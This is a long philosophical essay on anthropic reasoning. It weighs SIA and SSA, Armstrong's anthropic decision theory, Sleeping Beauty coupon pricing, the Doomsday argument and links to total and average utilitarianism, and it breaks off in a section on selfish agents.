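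*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that EDT ranks only the acts that are available. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday to a policy for the week, that is one of her available acts. She has nothing to update on yet, and she can see that taking both of Briggs's bets would lose her money, so she commits herself to refusing the waking bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't bind herself, then when she wakes she thinks tails twice as likely as heads and expects her choice to match the choice at her other waking. Given both beliefs, accepting is the better act. Losing money overall doesn't show that her later choice was a mistake, since by then she could no longer change the earlier one.

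One might object that if Beauty has to bind herself in advance not to act on a belief, the belief plays no role in her decisions. The essay answers that she uses her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make, and that she no longer has a decision to make about acts she has ruled out. A critic might also insist, as a basic principle, that choices should always be optimal ex ante. The essay doesn't claim to refute this, but points out that anyone who starts from that principle doesn't need a Dutch book to reach the conclusion.

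A commenter on the essay argued that an agent will make herself updateless if she expects to act against her present wishes later and is able to change herself. Given enough time, nearly every agent will descend from ones that did this, and hardly anyone will update anthropically, which seems strange if updating is correct. The reply was that those agents will have ancestors who bound them to be updateless and we have none, so what is best for us unsurprisingly differs from what they do.

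The replies about commitment seem to show that nobody can reliably take money from an evidential thirder who anticipates the bookie and can commit herself in advance. But she still loses £0.125 on average when she has to buy her coupons without having committed herself. Whether that loss counts against her depends on whether the Sunday standpoint matters at all on Monday, which may vary with the kind of agent. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a paper on the same family of problems, argues that the ex ante standpoint is the right one for AI and team agents, because such agents should care about how their actions affect the value of the whole game. The incubator is a harder case, because nobody existed beforehand to take that standpoint.

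### Which way the argument runs

Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers. This makes what one believes about a coin depend on a view about how to choose, and Briggs admits that the argument mixes practical with epistemic rationality. Briggs's defence is that the usual arguments for having probabilistic credences do the same. Dutch book arguments, for example, assume that one's beliefs should not lead to a sure loss of money.

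Even if we accept this defence, the result only links the choice of principle to the choice of decision theory. An evidential decision theorist can use it to argue against SIA, but someone confident of SIA can equally use it to argue against EDT. Briggs argues in the second direction too. In Technicolor Beauty, an irrelevant piece of paper changes the halfer's credence but not the thirder's, which is a reason to prefer thirding that doesn't depend on bets. Since the result pairs thirding with CDT, Briggs counts this as a point in favour of CDT, though perhaps a weak one.

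*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* asks what someone should believe if she is unsure whether EDT is correct. If her decision theory settles her anthropic principle, it seems that in the Sleeping Beauty problem her credence in heads should move toward 1/3 each time she reads a good argument for CDT, even though she has learned nothing about the coin. An updateless agent avoids this problem because her credences on waking don't affect what she does, but for the same reason her decision theory doesn't determine what those credences should be.

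All these results also depend on Beauty caring as much about money she receives at her other waking as about money she receives now. If she cared only about her current waking, she would ignore the coupon bought at the other one, and she would pay the same price under evidential decision theory as under causal decision theory, given the same credence.

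## Do an agent's values settle which principle it acts on?

Beauty would pay up to £2/3 for her coupon because she wanted as much money as possible and so added Monday's gains to Tuesday's. If she cares instead about how well her wakings go on average, the most she should pay falls to £1/2, even though the coin, the drug and the coupon stay the same. Armstrong designed anthropic decision theory (ADT) to explain such differences without first deciding what Beauty should believe when she wakes. It uses only what thirders and halfers already agree on, such as the fairness of the coin and what Beauty wants.

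### Deciding on Sunday

ADT begins with a principle that Armstrong calls anthropic diachronic consistency. An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her future copy won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit both of her later selves, since the drug erases only her memory of Monday. On Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the commitment. The argument for the principle is that a trader who foresees a change in an agent's preferences can make money by dealing with her before and after it. To prevent this, the agent might leave money in escrow, make a public promise, rewrite her own motives if she has access to them, or just decide to be a consistent person.

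The principle makes the difference between causal and evidential decision theory matter much less. If Beauty commits herself on Sunday, her commitment causes both later purchases, so even a causal decision theorist counts two coupons on tails. The two theories disagree only if she decides afresh each time she wakes. Someone who thinks Beauty should decide afresh will object that being able to commit is different from having committed. ADT's prices apply to an agent who has committed, or who acts as if she had.

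Suppose an agent is devoted to a cause, such as increasing the number of paperclips. She puts all her money into it, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. On Sunday she does the calculation that gives the ex ante optimal policy. The expected gain to the cause from buying at price x is 1 − 3x/2, so she commits herself to buying at any price below 2/3.

A total utilitarian instead cares about the money because it makes whoever receives it better off. But she also adds up the gains, so her calculation and her price are the same. A complete altruist would care about the coupon's seller too, so Armstrong supposes that the seller is a machine without consciousness. Beauty doesn't need to be that altruistic to pay 2/3. She can begrudge Cinderella a bar of chocolate, as long as she doesn't mind which of her own copies gets one.

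Now suppose that Beauty is an average utilitarian who counts only her copies, and who regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people. On tails each of them gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x. The expected gain is

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x

and she stops buying at 1/2.

*Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (Armstrong 2011) describes a case in which it makes sense to average over one's own days, odd as that may seem. Beauty receives her winnings as chocolate and eats it at once. A week after the experiment she wakes for good, and she values only the memory of the pleasure. On tails she eats chocolate on both days but remembers only one of them, so the second helping adds nothing.

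The Dutch books against halfers and thirders assumed that Beauty adds up her gains and losses. Armstrong points out that such arguments implicitly assume something about how much the copies value each other. Hitchcock's Dutch book leaves a causal halfer $5 poorer whatever happens. But if she counts the Sunday bet once and averages over her wakings, the two $10 losses on tails count as one, so she is $5 down on heads and $5 up on tails. She is still certain to lose money, but by her own standards she is not certain to be worse off.

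### Agents who had no Sunday

In the incubator problem, nobody exists before the coin toss, so nobody can commit to a choice beforehand. Armstrong therefore adds a principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in two problems, however they came to be there, if the agents are identical and face identical choices, with the same probabilities and with consequences they value equally.

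This lets us compare the incubator with a case in which a woman goes to sleep and a machine copies her if the coin lands tails. Before going to sleep, she would commit her successors to paying the same prices as Beauty. According to the principle, the people in the incubator should act as if they had such a predecessor. They should therefore pay up to 2/3 if they are devoted to a common cause or are total utilitarians, and up to 1/2 if they average over the copies.

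Armstrong supports the principle with a thought experiment. The researchers give Beauty another drug, which makes her forget her life before Monday but leaves her preferences, her knowledge and her way of making decisions intact. When she wakes, someone offers to restore the missing memories, for a fee, while she decides about the coupon. It seems she shouldn't pay, because she knows how the experiment works and would learn nothing more about the coin by remembering her childhood.

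This is less persuasive for someone who never had a past than for a woman who has forgotten hers. A person in the incubator might think her own creation is evidence about the coin, since tails created more people. She might also think Beauty has no such evidence, because Beauty knew she would wake. She would then deny that the two problems have the same probabilities. The principle rules out this reply by using only non-anthropic probabilities, which leave out the fact that anyone in particular exists. So it gives her a rule for acting but no reason to give up her view of the evidence.

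### Who belongs in the average

So far the average utilitarian has counted only copies of Beauty. Most average utilitarians care about everyone, so suppose that k other people exist whichever way the coin lands, and that the coupon doesn't affect them. On heads there are 1 + k people, one of whom loses x. On tails there are 2 + k people, two of whom gain 1 − x. The average utilitarian is indifferent when the expected loss equals the expected gain:

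x/(1 + k) = 2(1 − x)/(2 + k)

Solving for x gives a highest price of (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k).

| Other people she counts | Highest price | As a decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 22/34 | 0.647 |
| Very many | just under 2/3 | 0.667 |

SSA produces the same numbers. When Beauty put ten bystanders in her reference class, her credence in heads fell to 6/17, which left 11/17, or 22/34, for tails. The general formula for her credence in tails is also (2 + 2k)/(4 + 3k), though k is now the number of bystanders in her reference class rather than the number of people who share the average with her. Armstrong sees a close analogy between a paradox of SSA, that changing the reference class changes one's probabilities, and a difficulty for average utilitarianism, that changing the population one cares about changes one's decisions.

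In the Sleeping Beauty problem, the slogan that average utilitarians act like followers of SSA therefore holds only if the agent ignores everyone who isn't a copy of her, which gives a price of 1/2. With eight billion other people in the average, the price is less than a billionth of a pound below 2/3, so an average utilitarian of the kind that philosophers usually discuss would be practically indistinguishable from a total utilitarian.

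The formula also shows that the incubator argument gives a price of 1/2 only if the imagined predecessor helps to set the policy and is then left out of the average. If the predecessor counts as one more member of the population, k is 1 and the price is 4/7.

The average can also cover too few people. Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2011 post, imagines pulling a hundred people off the street and tossing a coin. The organisers tell 99 of them how it landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. Suppose you hear "heads" and are offered a ticket that costs $x and pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If you average over all one hundred people and expect everyone who hears "heads" to buy, then 99 people each gain $(1 − x) on heads and one person loses $x on tails. You should therefore pay up to $0.99, which is also the common-sense answer. What you heard affects the price even though you never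 updated a credence, because many more people hear "heads" when the coin lands heads.

But suppose you average only over the people who hear "heads". Their average gain is 1 − x if the coin landed heads, and their average loss is x if it landed tails, so you should pay no more than $0.50. This is another form of the objection that the minimal reference class, used as a rule for belief, makes people ignore good evidence. But someone who values the narrow average needn't be wrong about the coin, and she might agree that the organisers usually tell the truth. So an objection that counts heavily against a rule for belief may show only that the matching value is eccentric.

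### Why the prices match

The matches follow from the way an agent calculates the value of a bet. For each world w, let prior(w) be its non-anthropic probability and n(w) the number of copies who make the linked choice. Let N(w) be the number of people in the average, and X(w) what each copy gains by accepting the bet. A total utilitarian accepts when the sum of

prior(w) × n(w) × X(w)

over all worlds is positive. An average utilitarian accepts when the sum of

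prior(w) × n(w)/N(w) × X(w)

is positive.

A causal decision theorist who counts only her own gain of X(w) accepts the same bets as the total utilitarian if she uses SIA. If she uses SSA, she accepts the same bets as the average utilitarian, with N(w) now the size of her reference class. The factors multiplying X(w) are the weights SIA and SSA give each world. The total utilitarian uses n(w) because that many copies will gain or lose, while the follower of SIA uses it because she might be any one of those copies.

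The match holds only if every copy receives the same payoff and the bet affects nobody else and leaves the number of people unchanged. Under these conditions, people's existing wellbeing is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so it cancels out. Suppose instead that pressing a button creates a hundred people with a wellbeing of 10 each, in a world where the average is already 10. This raises the total by 1,000 and leaves the average unchanged, so a total utilitarian has a strong reason to press the button and an average utilitarian has none. Neither SIA nor SSA has anything corresponding to this difference.

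The gains from different wakings must also add up, and whether they do depends on the bet as well as on the agent. Suppose Beauty is devoted to her cause and must guess the coin each time she wakes. If the researchers donate £1 to it for every correct guess, guessing tails is worth twice as much as guessing heads. If they make a single donation of £1 for guessing correctly throughout the experiment, the two guesses are worth the same. She looks like a thirder in the first case and a halfer in the second, although her values are the same in both.

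### The philosopher's bets

Bostrom's Presumptuous Philosopher is so sure of living in the larger universe that he dismisses the physicists' experiment. In Armstrong's version, the smaller universe has a trillion observers, one of whom is the philosopher. The larger universe has a trillion trillion trillion observers, including a trillion trillion copies of him. Physics gives the two universes equal probability.

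If the philosopher is a total utilitarian, he will bet on the larger universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, risking a trillion trillion pounds to win one. He accepts these odds because a trillion trillion philosophers each win a pound if he is right, while only one loses the bet if he is wrong. Armstrong finds this no more counterintuitive than any other case of maximising expected utility with enormous stakes and tiny probabilities.

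This makes sense of the bets without assuming that the philosopher has special knowledge of physics. Similarly, a doctor with one shipment of medicine might think an epidemic is equally likely to have struck a village of a hundred people or a city of a million. She would send the medicine to the city because it could help more people there.

In practice, though, the total utilitarian is as hard to sway as Bostrom's philosopher, because the number of his copies would outweigh the experiment's result. ADT removes his reason to tell the physicists that their question is settled, but it gives him hardly any reason to wait for their answer before he bets. ADT addresses only the philosopher's confidence, so it resolves the paradox only if that, rather than his stubbornness, was the absurd part.

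An average utilitarian who counts everybody bets at even odds instead. Philosophers make up one trillionth of the population in both universes, so a pound for each of them raises the average by the same amount in either. Armstrong suspects that most readers imagine a philosopher who doesn't care about his copies and a Beauty who cares about hers, which may explain why many people find the thirder sensible and the philosopher ridiculous.

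### The Doomsday coupon

SSA leads to the Doomsday argument by raising the probability of a short human future. ADT uses no anthropic credences, so Armstrong has to restate the argument as a choice. He imagines two equally probable events. One ensures that humanity survives, so many more people will live, and the other has nothing to do with survival. The agent chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if the unrelated event occurs.

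Suppose that each event has a probability of 1/2, that N people will ever live if humanity dies out soon, and that 100N will live if it survives. An average utilitarian divides each pound by the number of people who ever live. The survival coupon pays only in the populous world, so its expected value is

½ × 1/(100N) = 0.005/N

When the independent coupon pays, the total population is equally likely to be N or 100N. Its expected value is

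½ × (½ × 1/N + ½ × 1/(100N)) = 0.2525/N

which is 50.5 times as much.

Someone who uses SSA, with all humans in the reference class, arrives at the same ratio through her credences. She weights survival by ½ × 1/100 and extinction by ½, so she gives survival a probability of 1/101. The unrelated event keeps its probability of 1/2, which is 50.5 times as high. A total utilitarian using ADT values both coupons at 50p. The average utilitarian also gives survival a probability of 1/2, and prefers the coupon on the unrelated event only because a pound makes less difference to the average when there are more people. If we watched her choose and took her for a total utilitarian, we would wrongly conclude that she thinks humanity almost certainly doomed.

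Armstrong calls this a quirk of the average utilitarian's preferences and concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the objective probabilities imply. He is right about this agent's preferences. Her choice of coupon doesn't even show what she would pay to prevent extinction, since that depends on whether future people would raise the average. But his conclusion about extinction doesn't follow from the coupons, which show only that an agent could behave as if she accepted the Doomsday argument when she doesn't. Someone who accepts SSA for other reasons still gives survival a probability of 1/101, and the calculation doesn't show that she is mistaken.

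### When the agents aren't identical

The prices above all assume that the agents are exact copies, who must decide alike. To cover other agents, Armstrong introduces the self-confirming linking, a link between two agents' decisions that the agents make true by both believing in it.

Suppose two identical players face a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. If they believe they will choose alike, both cooperate, which makes the belief true. If they believe they will choose differently, both defect, which makes the belief false. Only the first belief, or "linking", is self-confirming. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the non-anthropic probabilities.

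For instance, suppose that two agents devoted to the same cause each have an independent 50% chance of finding the coupon attractive and valuing it at 5p more than its face value. They can safely assume that they will decide alike at any price below £2/3 or more than 5p above it. They can't assume this for prices in between, because if they did, an agent who liked the coupon would buy it and an agent who didn't would refuse. So neither buys in that range.

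Linkings also help with Technicolor Beauty, where the coloured paper led the evidential halfer to overpay. An ADT agent knows that the colour doesn't affect her decision, so she treats the two wakings as linked and still pays 2/3 if she adds up her gains.

Agents who differ may disagree about how to divide what they gain by cooperating. Armstrong assumes some agreed way of dividing it but doesn't supply one. He also leaves aside agents who are likely but not certain to decide alike.

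A causal decision theorist's belief that everyone decides independently is a self-confirming linking too. A total utilitarian who holds this belief, gives heads a probability of 1/2 and has made no commitment will pay at most 1/2, like any causal halfer, even though she has the same values as the total utilitarian who pays 2/3. So an agent's values determine how much she will pay only in combination with a view about which decisions are linked to hers, and that question is a large part of what causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about.

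### From acting like a thirder to being one

In these results, total utilitarians act like followers of SIA, and average utilitarians, with the right population, act like followers of SSA. If agents can have either set of values, however intelligent they are, it seems they can have either principle too. This might suggest that an anthropic principle is one of an agent's values. In the forum exchange about this thesis, one participant objected that the match between moral and anthropic theories is a neat calculation trick, and that it takes a further argument to show that the match means anything deeper.

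The objection is partly unfair to ADT. The prices do match because multiplying either the probability or the value by n(w) gives the same product. But Armstrong starts from the Sunday probabilities and the agent's goals and works out the policy she would choose in advance. He doesn't start from SIA and move n(w) from the probability to the value. So he shows that agents with shared goals can choose a good policy without an anthropic credence.

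Even if an agent's values settle its policy, that isn't enough for the bold thesis, because the same policy is compatible with more than one credence. A thirder and a halfer who are both total utilitarians and both follow ADT will pay up to 2/3 for the coupon and still disagree about how likely it is that the coin landed heads. Similarly, a novelist who keeps her only manuscript at home may spend as much on smoke alarms as someone who has less to lose but thinks a fire twice as likely, and it would be strange to conclude from this that the risk of fire is a matter of values.

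A puzzle by the forum user Psy-kosh, which comes up in the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post, shows a gap between credence and action even when everyone agrees about the credence. Organisers toss a fair coin and hide the result from ten people. On heads they pick one of the ten at random to be a decider, and on tails they pick nine. The deciders, who can't talk to each other, answer "yea" or "nay", and a charity receives one donation that depends on their common answer. "Nay" is worth $700 either way, and "yea" is worth $100 on heads and $1,000 on tails.

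Suppose the organisers tell you that you are a decider. You had one chance in ten of hearing this on heads and nine in ten on tails, so you should now be 90% confident of tails. At that credence, "yea" seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, well above the $700 for "nay". But if the group had agreed on a policy beforehand, "yea" would have been worth only ½ × $100 + ½ × $1,000 = $550. People who care only about the charity should therefore all plan to answer "nay", which is also what someone who still gave tails a probability of 1/2 would choose.

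If the organisers pay each decider personally, "yea" becomes the better policy. Its expected payment per person is ½ × ($100 + 9 × $1,000)/10 = $455, compared with $350 for "nay". The best answer depends on whether the payments add up, just as the price of Beauty's coupon does, but a decider's credence in tails is 90% in both versions. People who answer "nay" for the sake of the charity act as if the coin were still even, but they would be wrong to believe that it is. At least in this case, acting as if the probability were 1/2 doesn't show that 1/2 is the right credence for an agent with those values.

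A defender of the bold thesis can reply that the two problems differ. If the organisers ran the game many times, any player could record the games in which she was a decider, and she would find that about 90% of them were tails. Beauty has no similar record that both sides would accept, since she can count by wakings or by experiments. This is a fair reply, but it depends on a claim from outside ADT, that no fact makes one of Beauty's possible credences correct. Armstrong accepts that claim in the 2017 paper, but he argues for it separately, and the coupon prices would be the same if it were false.

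Armstrong's conclusions are more cautious than the thesis. He calls his agents "SIA-like" and "SSA-like", and he presents ADT in its general form as a practical way to secure certain gains, without claiming it is the ideal decision theory. In a reply under the 2011 post, he writes that SIA-like behaviour from selfless agents "isn't the same as saying ADT says selfless agents should follow SIA".

He has also changed his mind about anthropic probabilities. In a later post, *Anthropic probabilities*, he accepts that they exist and says that different ones answer different questions. Armstrong (2021) repeats this view in *Anthropics*. If it is right, a thirder and a halfer may each be correctly answering a different question. Beauty's values could then give her a reason to ask one question rather than the other, but they wouldn't change the answer to either.

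ADT supports the more modest claim that an agent's values help determine how she should bet when her copies share her goals. This doesn't make the bet a matter of taste. If average utilitarianism is false, an agent who chooses the independent Doomsday coupon because she is an average utilitarian has made a mistake about ethics, though she may still be right about humanity's chances of survival.

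## Do arguments in population ethics count for or against SIA and SSA?

If the choice between SIA and SSA depended on which theory of the good is true, philosophers' objections to total and average utilitarianism would bear on what Beauty should believe. An argument against average utilitarianism would count against SSA, and an argument against total utilitarianism would count against SIA.

Wei Dai considers this kind of transfer in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*. An updateless agent turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, so someone with firm views about evidence and weak views about morality could adjust her morality to fit, while someone with firm views about morality and weak views about evidence could adjust her view of the evidence. A third option is to deny that the two are closely related. Wei Dai reports wavering between the first two. One way to decide is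 to check whether the best-known objections in ethics are still forceful when applied to a rule for belief.

### Ancient Egyptians and distant observers

Derek Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that average utilitarians would have to study Egyptology before having a child. A child with a lifetime wellbeing of 50 would raise the average if everyone else who ever lives averages 49, but lower it if they average 51. How well the ancient Egyptians lived could therefore determine whether average utilitarianism favors having the child, yet their lives seem irrelevant to that decision.

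SSA has a similar oddity, because bystanders in the reference class change Beauty's credence in heads even if they lived long ago in another galaxy. The Doomsday argument raised the probability of a short human future from 10% to over 99%, but only to about 12% if the reference class also includes a quadrillion ancient aliens. So a follower of SSA who wants to know how much to worry about extinction should study the history of aliens.

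People try to escape the two objections in similar ways. Kalle Grill takes the average within each generation and adds up the averages, which keeps the Egyptians out of today's figure. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. For example, aliens born in the same year as the child might count toward the same average. A follower of SSA can likewise leave the ancients out of her reference class, but she still has to ask whether the people who remain are relevant.

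Still, the objections concern different facts. Under average utilitarianism, a million extra Egyptians with exactly average lives would not affect whether having the child was good, whereas a million extra observers would affect the probabilities SSA assigns, however well or badly they lived.

The complaint about irrelevance also needs a different defence in each case. A reason for or against having a child should presumably come from the people the choice affects, and nobody can affect the Egyptians now. But facts about people you will never meet can be relevant to what you should believe. If you win a raffle, how surprised you should be depends partly on how many tickets were sold in a distant town. Distant observers would be relevant to Beauty in the same way if she were a random draw from a class that included them. A critic of SSA has to argue that she isn't, and Parfit's point about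 children doesn't support that claim.

### Alone in the universe

Solipsism, the hypothesis that only you exist, is a closer match. Tarsney (2021) argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that even a tiny credence in solipsism can determine an average utilitarian's decisions. In the main example, Ava gives solipsism a one-in-a-billion chance. She believes that if solipsism is false, the world contains 10¹⁸ beings with wellbeing, a low estimate even if only mammals count. She can take one unit of wellbeing for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

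If the others are real, helping them raises the average by 10⁶/10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹². If Ava is alone, taking the unit herself raises the average by one unit, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that has an expected value of 10⁻⁹. The selfish option has a thousand times the expected value of the generous one, although Ava is almost certain that it does a millionth as much good.

SSA gives the same figures, but as degrees of belief. If solipsism is true, you are the whole reference class. If the class would otherwise have 10¹⁸ members, you are 10¹⁸ times as likely to be this particular one under solipsism, so odds of a billion to one against solipsism become a billion to one in favour. The same ratio applies to Ava, who must give her own interests a billion times as much weight as anyone else's.

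But Ava remains almost certain that other people exist. If she also used SSA, the two effects would multiply, and she would weight her own interests by 10²⁷. She can accept either the theory of value or SSA without the other, and each has its own effect.

The possible remedies differ too. An average utilitarian could keep her view by adopting a special rule for choosing under uncertainty, or by accepting that she ought to be selfish. Neither would help a follower of SSA, because she would still believe she was alone, however she made her choices.

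### The Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarianism leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, even though its members' lives are "barely worth living" (quoted in *How important is population ethics*, 2014). For instance, if ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 100, any population of more than a hundred trillion people, each with a wellbeing of 0.01, has a higher total.

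Carlsmith compares the Repugnant Conclusion with the Presumptuous Philosopher, whose conclusion he thinks followers of SIA should consider simply accepting. In both cases a simple theory multiplies by the number of people, so a large enough number outweighs everything else. He describes some ethicists as so determined to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion that they ended up with worse positions, such as preferring to create people in torment over adding many people whose lives are only slightly good. He suspects that SIA's critics have made a similar mistake by letting one case decide the matter, though he takes no position on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. He also sees a similarity between total utilitarianism and SIA. Total utilitarians care about people who will never exist unless someone creates them, and a follower of SIA thinks of herself as a possible person who might never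 have existed.

This comparison gives someone who accepted the Repugnant Conclusion for the sake of a simple theory some reason to tolerate SIA's implications too. But that reason holds only if the alternatives to SIA are as bad as the alternatives to total utilitarianism, which she would have to check separately. The comparison also leaves out what makes the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant, which is the poor quality of the lives, since the philosopher's copies might all be flourishing.

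In Wei Dai's version of the story, the physicists' experiment costs a dollar, and skipping it kills someone if the smaller universe is the real one. The two universes are equally likely on physical grounds, but the larger one contains a trillion times as many people facing this choice. An updateless agent who adds up gains and losses skips the experiment, because a trillion people each save a dollar for every person who dies. Many of us find that trade monstrous. A follower of SIA who thinks only about her own situation also skips it, because she puts the chance of a death at about one in a trillion, and most people run greater risks than that to save a dollar. Both agents make the same choice using the same arithmetic, but the moral objection applies only to the first agent's reasoning.

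Astronomical observations can also count for or against the philosopher's way of betting, but they can't show whether a vast population with barely good lives is better than ten billion people with excellent ones. One commenter on the post defended the philosopher by saying that the known universe has kept getting bigger. Another replied that the steady state theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory did, and was rejected.

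Ethicists have also tried compromises. On a variable value view, extra people add a lot of value to a small population and very little to a large one. In one of Tarsney's examples, the value of a population of N people works out, after a little algebra, as their average wellbeing times N/(N + 1 billion). If an agent with this view faces a bet that leaves the size of the population unchanged, she weights each world by

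prior(w) × n(w)/(N(w) + 1 billion)

where n(w) is the number of copies who gain or lose. These are exactly the weights of a follower of SSA whose reference class includes a billion bystanders in every world. The ethicist can choose a billion because it fits her judgement about when new lives stop adding much. The follower of SSA can't choose it, since the bystanders have to exist.

### Infinite populations

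If you give any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers who share your evidence, SIA makes you certain that the universe is infinite. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, prefers SIA to SSA but considers this a serious problem. Total utilitarians who maximise expected value have a similar problem when they make choices, because they should sacrifice any finite benefit for any chance of creating infinitely many good lives.

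Infinite worlds are also hard to compare, both for SIA and for views that rank worlds by adding up wellbeing. Suppose God flips a coin and makes one infinite set of happy copies of you if it lands heads, and two such sets if it lands tails. If the sets were finite and equal in size, SIA would favour tails and the tails world would have more total wellbeing. Neither is true here, because twice infinity is no larger than infinity.

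SSA and average utilitarianism do no better, because both divide by the size of the population. Gunter compares the problem to fishing in a lake with infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, where no simple division gives the chance of catching a large one. SSA can also make you certain that the universe is finite, because if only a few observers in an infinite reference class could be you, the fraction n/N is zero. Similarly, if an average utilitarian lives among infinitely many people, helping finitely many of them doesn't change the average.

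But the parallel fails in a case from the comments on Wei Dai's post. Imagine an endless list of theories, each with finitely many observers. The first has a trillion, the second a trillion trillion, and so on, and the nth theory has a prior probability of 1/2ⁿ. Under SIA, each theory gets half a trillion times as much weight as the one before, so the weights have no finite sum and can't be rescaled to add up to 1. A total utilitarian has no finite expected total here either, but she can still make some choices. If she can help one person by the same amount whichever theory is true, she only has to compare the world with and without her help. A follower of SIA can't ignore the rest of the sum, because a theory's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

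Carlsmith takes some comfort from infinities also troubling expected utility theory and population ethics. This is a fair reply to someone who would reject SIA only because infinities cause it problems. But a solution in ethics might not help SIA. If we limit how much value extra lives can add, a total utilitarian no longer has reason to pursue infinite populations above all else, but a follower of SIA is still just as certain that she lives among infinitely many people.

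### Who counts

The two views in each pair also count different things. SIA counts observers with exactly your evidence, while total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing. Suppose we add a trillion happy people to a world, all of whom know that they aren't you. A total utilitarian thinks this makes the world far better, but a follower of SIA thinks the world is no more likely to be the actual one. If we instead add one observer who shares your present evidence but whose life as a whole has a wellbeing of zero, a follower of SIA gives the world more weight, but a total utilitarian thinks it is no better.

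SSA averages over observers, while average utilitarianism averages over beings with wellbeing. A mouse that can suffer belongs in the second average even if it never thinks about its location, and a machine that reasons about its location but feels nothing might belong only in the first. Average utilitarianism also usually averages over whole lives, whereas Sleeping Beauty needs a rule that counts moments. Wellbeing, unlike a number of observers, can also be negative. If everyone lives in agony at −100, adding people at −90 raises the average, a well-known problem for average utilitarianism that has no counterpart for SSA.

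A person can also consistently accept one member of a pair without the other. A total utilitarian in the incubator can be a halfer. If everyone in it would be equally happy, she thinks that the tails world would be twice as good as the heads world and that the two are equally likely. If she became an average utilitarian, she would change her mind about the first claim but have no reason to reconsider the second.

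In the forum thread *SSA vs. SIA*, the participant jessicata pairs SIA with total utilitarianism and SSA with average utilitarianism. The original poster replies that a total utilitarian need not believe SIA, because theories of value concern how people ought to act, whereas SIA and SSA make predictions. This reply won't persuade people who think anthropic principles are values, because they would doubt, as a third participant does, that SIA and SSA are about facts at all. The halfer's case is better evidence against the pairing, because it requires only that her two opinions are consistent.

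### Choosing behind a veil

In the same thread, jessicata gives a reason for the pairing beyond the similar formulas. The argument uses the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose between worlds without knowing who they will be. If you are self-interested and expect to be a random inhabitant of whichever world is actual, as under SSA, you want average welfare to be high.

To get total utilitarianism from SIA, jessicata adds filler observers to each world until every world has the same population. The fillers can tell that they are fillers and have zero wellbeing. Adding them doesn't change what SIA implies for anyone else, but someone who might turn out to be a filler wants total wellbeing to be high.

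Without the fillers, a self-interested follower of SIA instead expects a level of wellbeing equal to the expected total wellbeing divided by the expected population. Tarsney discusses this same formula as Teruji Thomas's extension of *average* utilitarianism to uncertain outcomes, and tests it on two lotteries that depend on a fair coin.

| | Heads | Tails | Value on Thomas's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
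| First lottery | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| Second lottery | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

The second lottery has the higher average whichever way the coin lands, and Tarsney considers this a strong objection to the rule that favours the first. The chooser behind the veil also prefers the first lottery if she uses SIA. It gives her nine chances in ten of being one of the people at 20, so she expects 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 19. SIA therefore fits a version of average utilitarianism as well, and it supports total utilitarianism only if we also assume that never existing is equivalent to a life at zero. Someone who can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion could reject that assumption and keep SIA.

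SSA is more vulnerable than SIA to arguments in population ethics, because average utilitarianism follows from SSA and the self-interested veil without fillers. If average utilitarianism is false, SSA and the veil argument can't both be right. Suppose you are 80% confident of SSA and, independently, 50% confident that the veil is a sound way to find the true theory of the good. If you then become certain that average utilitarianism is false, your confidence in SSA should fall to 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If you had been only 10% confident of the veil, it should fall to about 78%. Objections to average utilitarianism can therefore be evidence against SSA only to the extent that you trust the veil, and the shared mathematics gives you no reason to trust it.

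## What is left to settle for an agent that cares only about itself?

Total and average utilitarians disagree about how to combine the gains of several people. An egoist considers only her own gains, but she still needs to know at what odds to bet. A forum commenter illustrated the difficulty with a story. God tossed a coin to decide whether to create one inhabited continent (heads) or two (tails). Your government is considering an expedition to look for another civilisation. If you are alone, it will lose $3 million. If you are not, trade will leave each civilisation $2 million richer.

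Before the toss, the expedition's expected effect on average wealth is ½ × (−3) + ½ × 2 = −0.5 million dollars, and its expected effect on total wealth is ½ × (−3) + ½ × 4 = +0.5 million dollars. A government that cares about the average should therefore stay at home, as if it used SSA, and one that cares about the total should set sail, as if it used SIA. But the commenter couldn't work out what a government should do if it cares only about its own treasury, and half suspected that the question was ill-defined.

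Such a government could decide using its credences. Under SIA, the chance of having neighbours is 2/3, and the expedition gains a third of a million dollars on average. Under SSA, the chance is 1/2, and the expedition loses half a million on average. So the government seems to need the probability that SIA and SSA disagree about. If the choice between them were only about how to value one's copies, an agent indifferent to its copies would have no such choice left to make.

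### Two kinds of selfishness

Armstrong replies that "selfish" is too vague to determine a price. He compares selfish copies to two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things. Identical copies of Beauty can likewise each want everything for "me" and disagree about which of them should get the chocolate. Values defined with words like "me" or "here" are called indexical.

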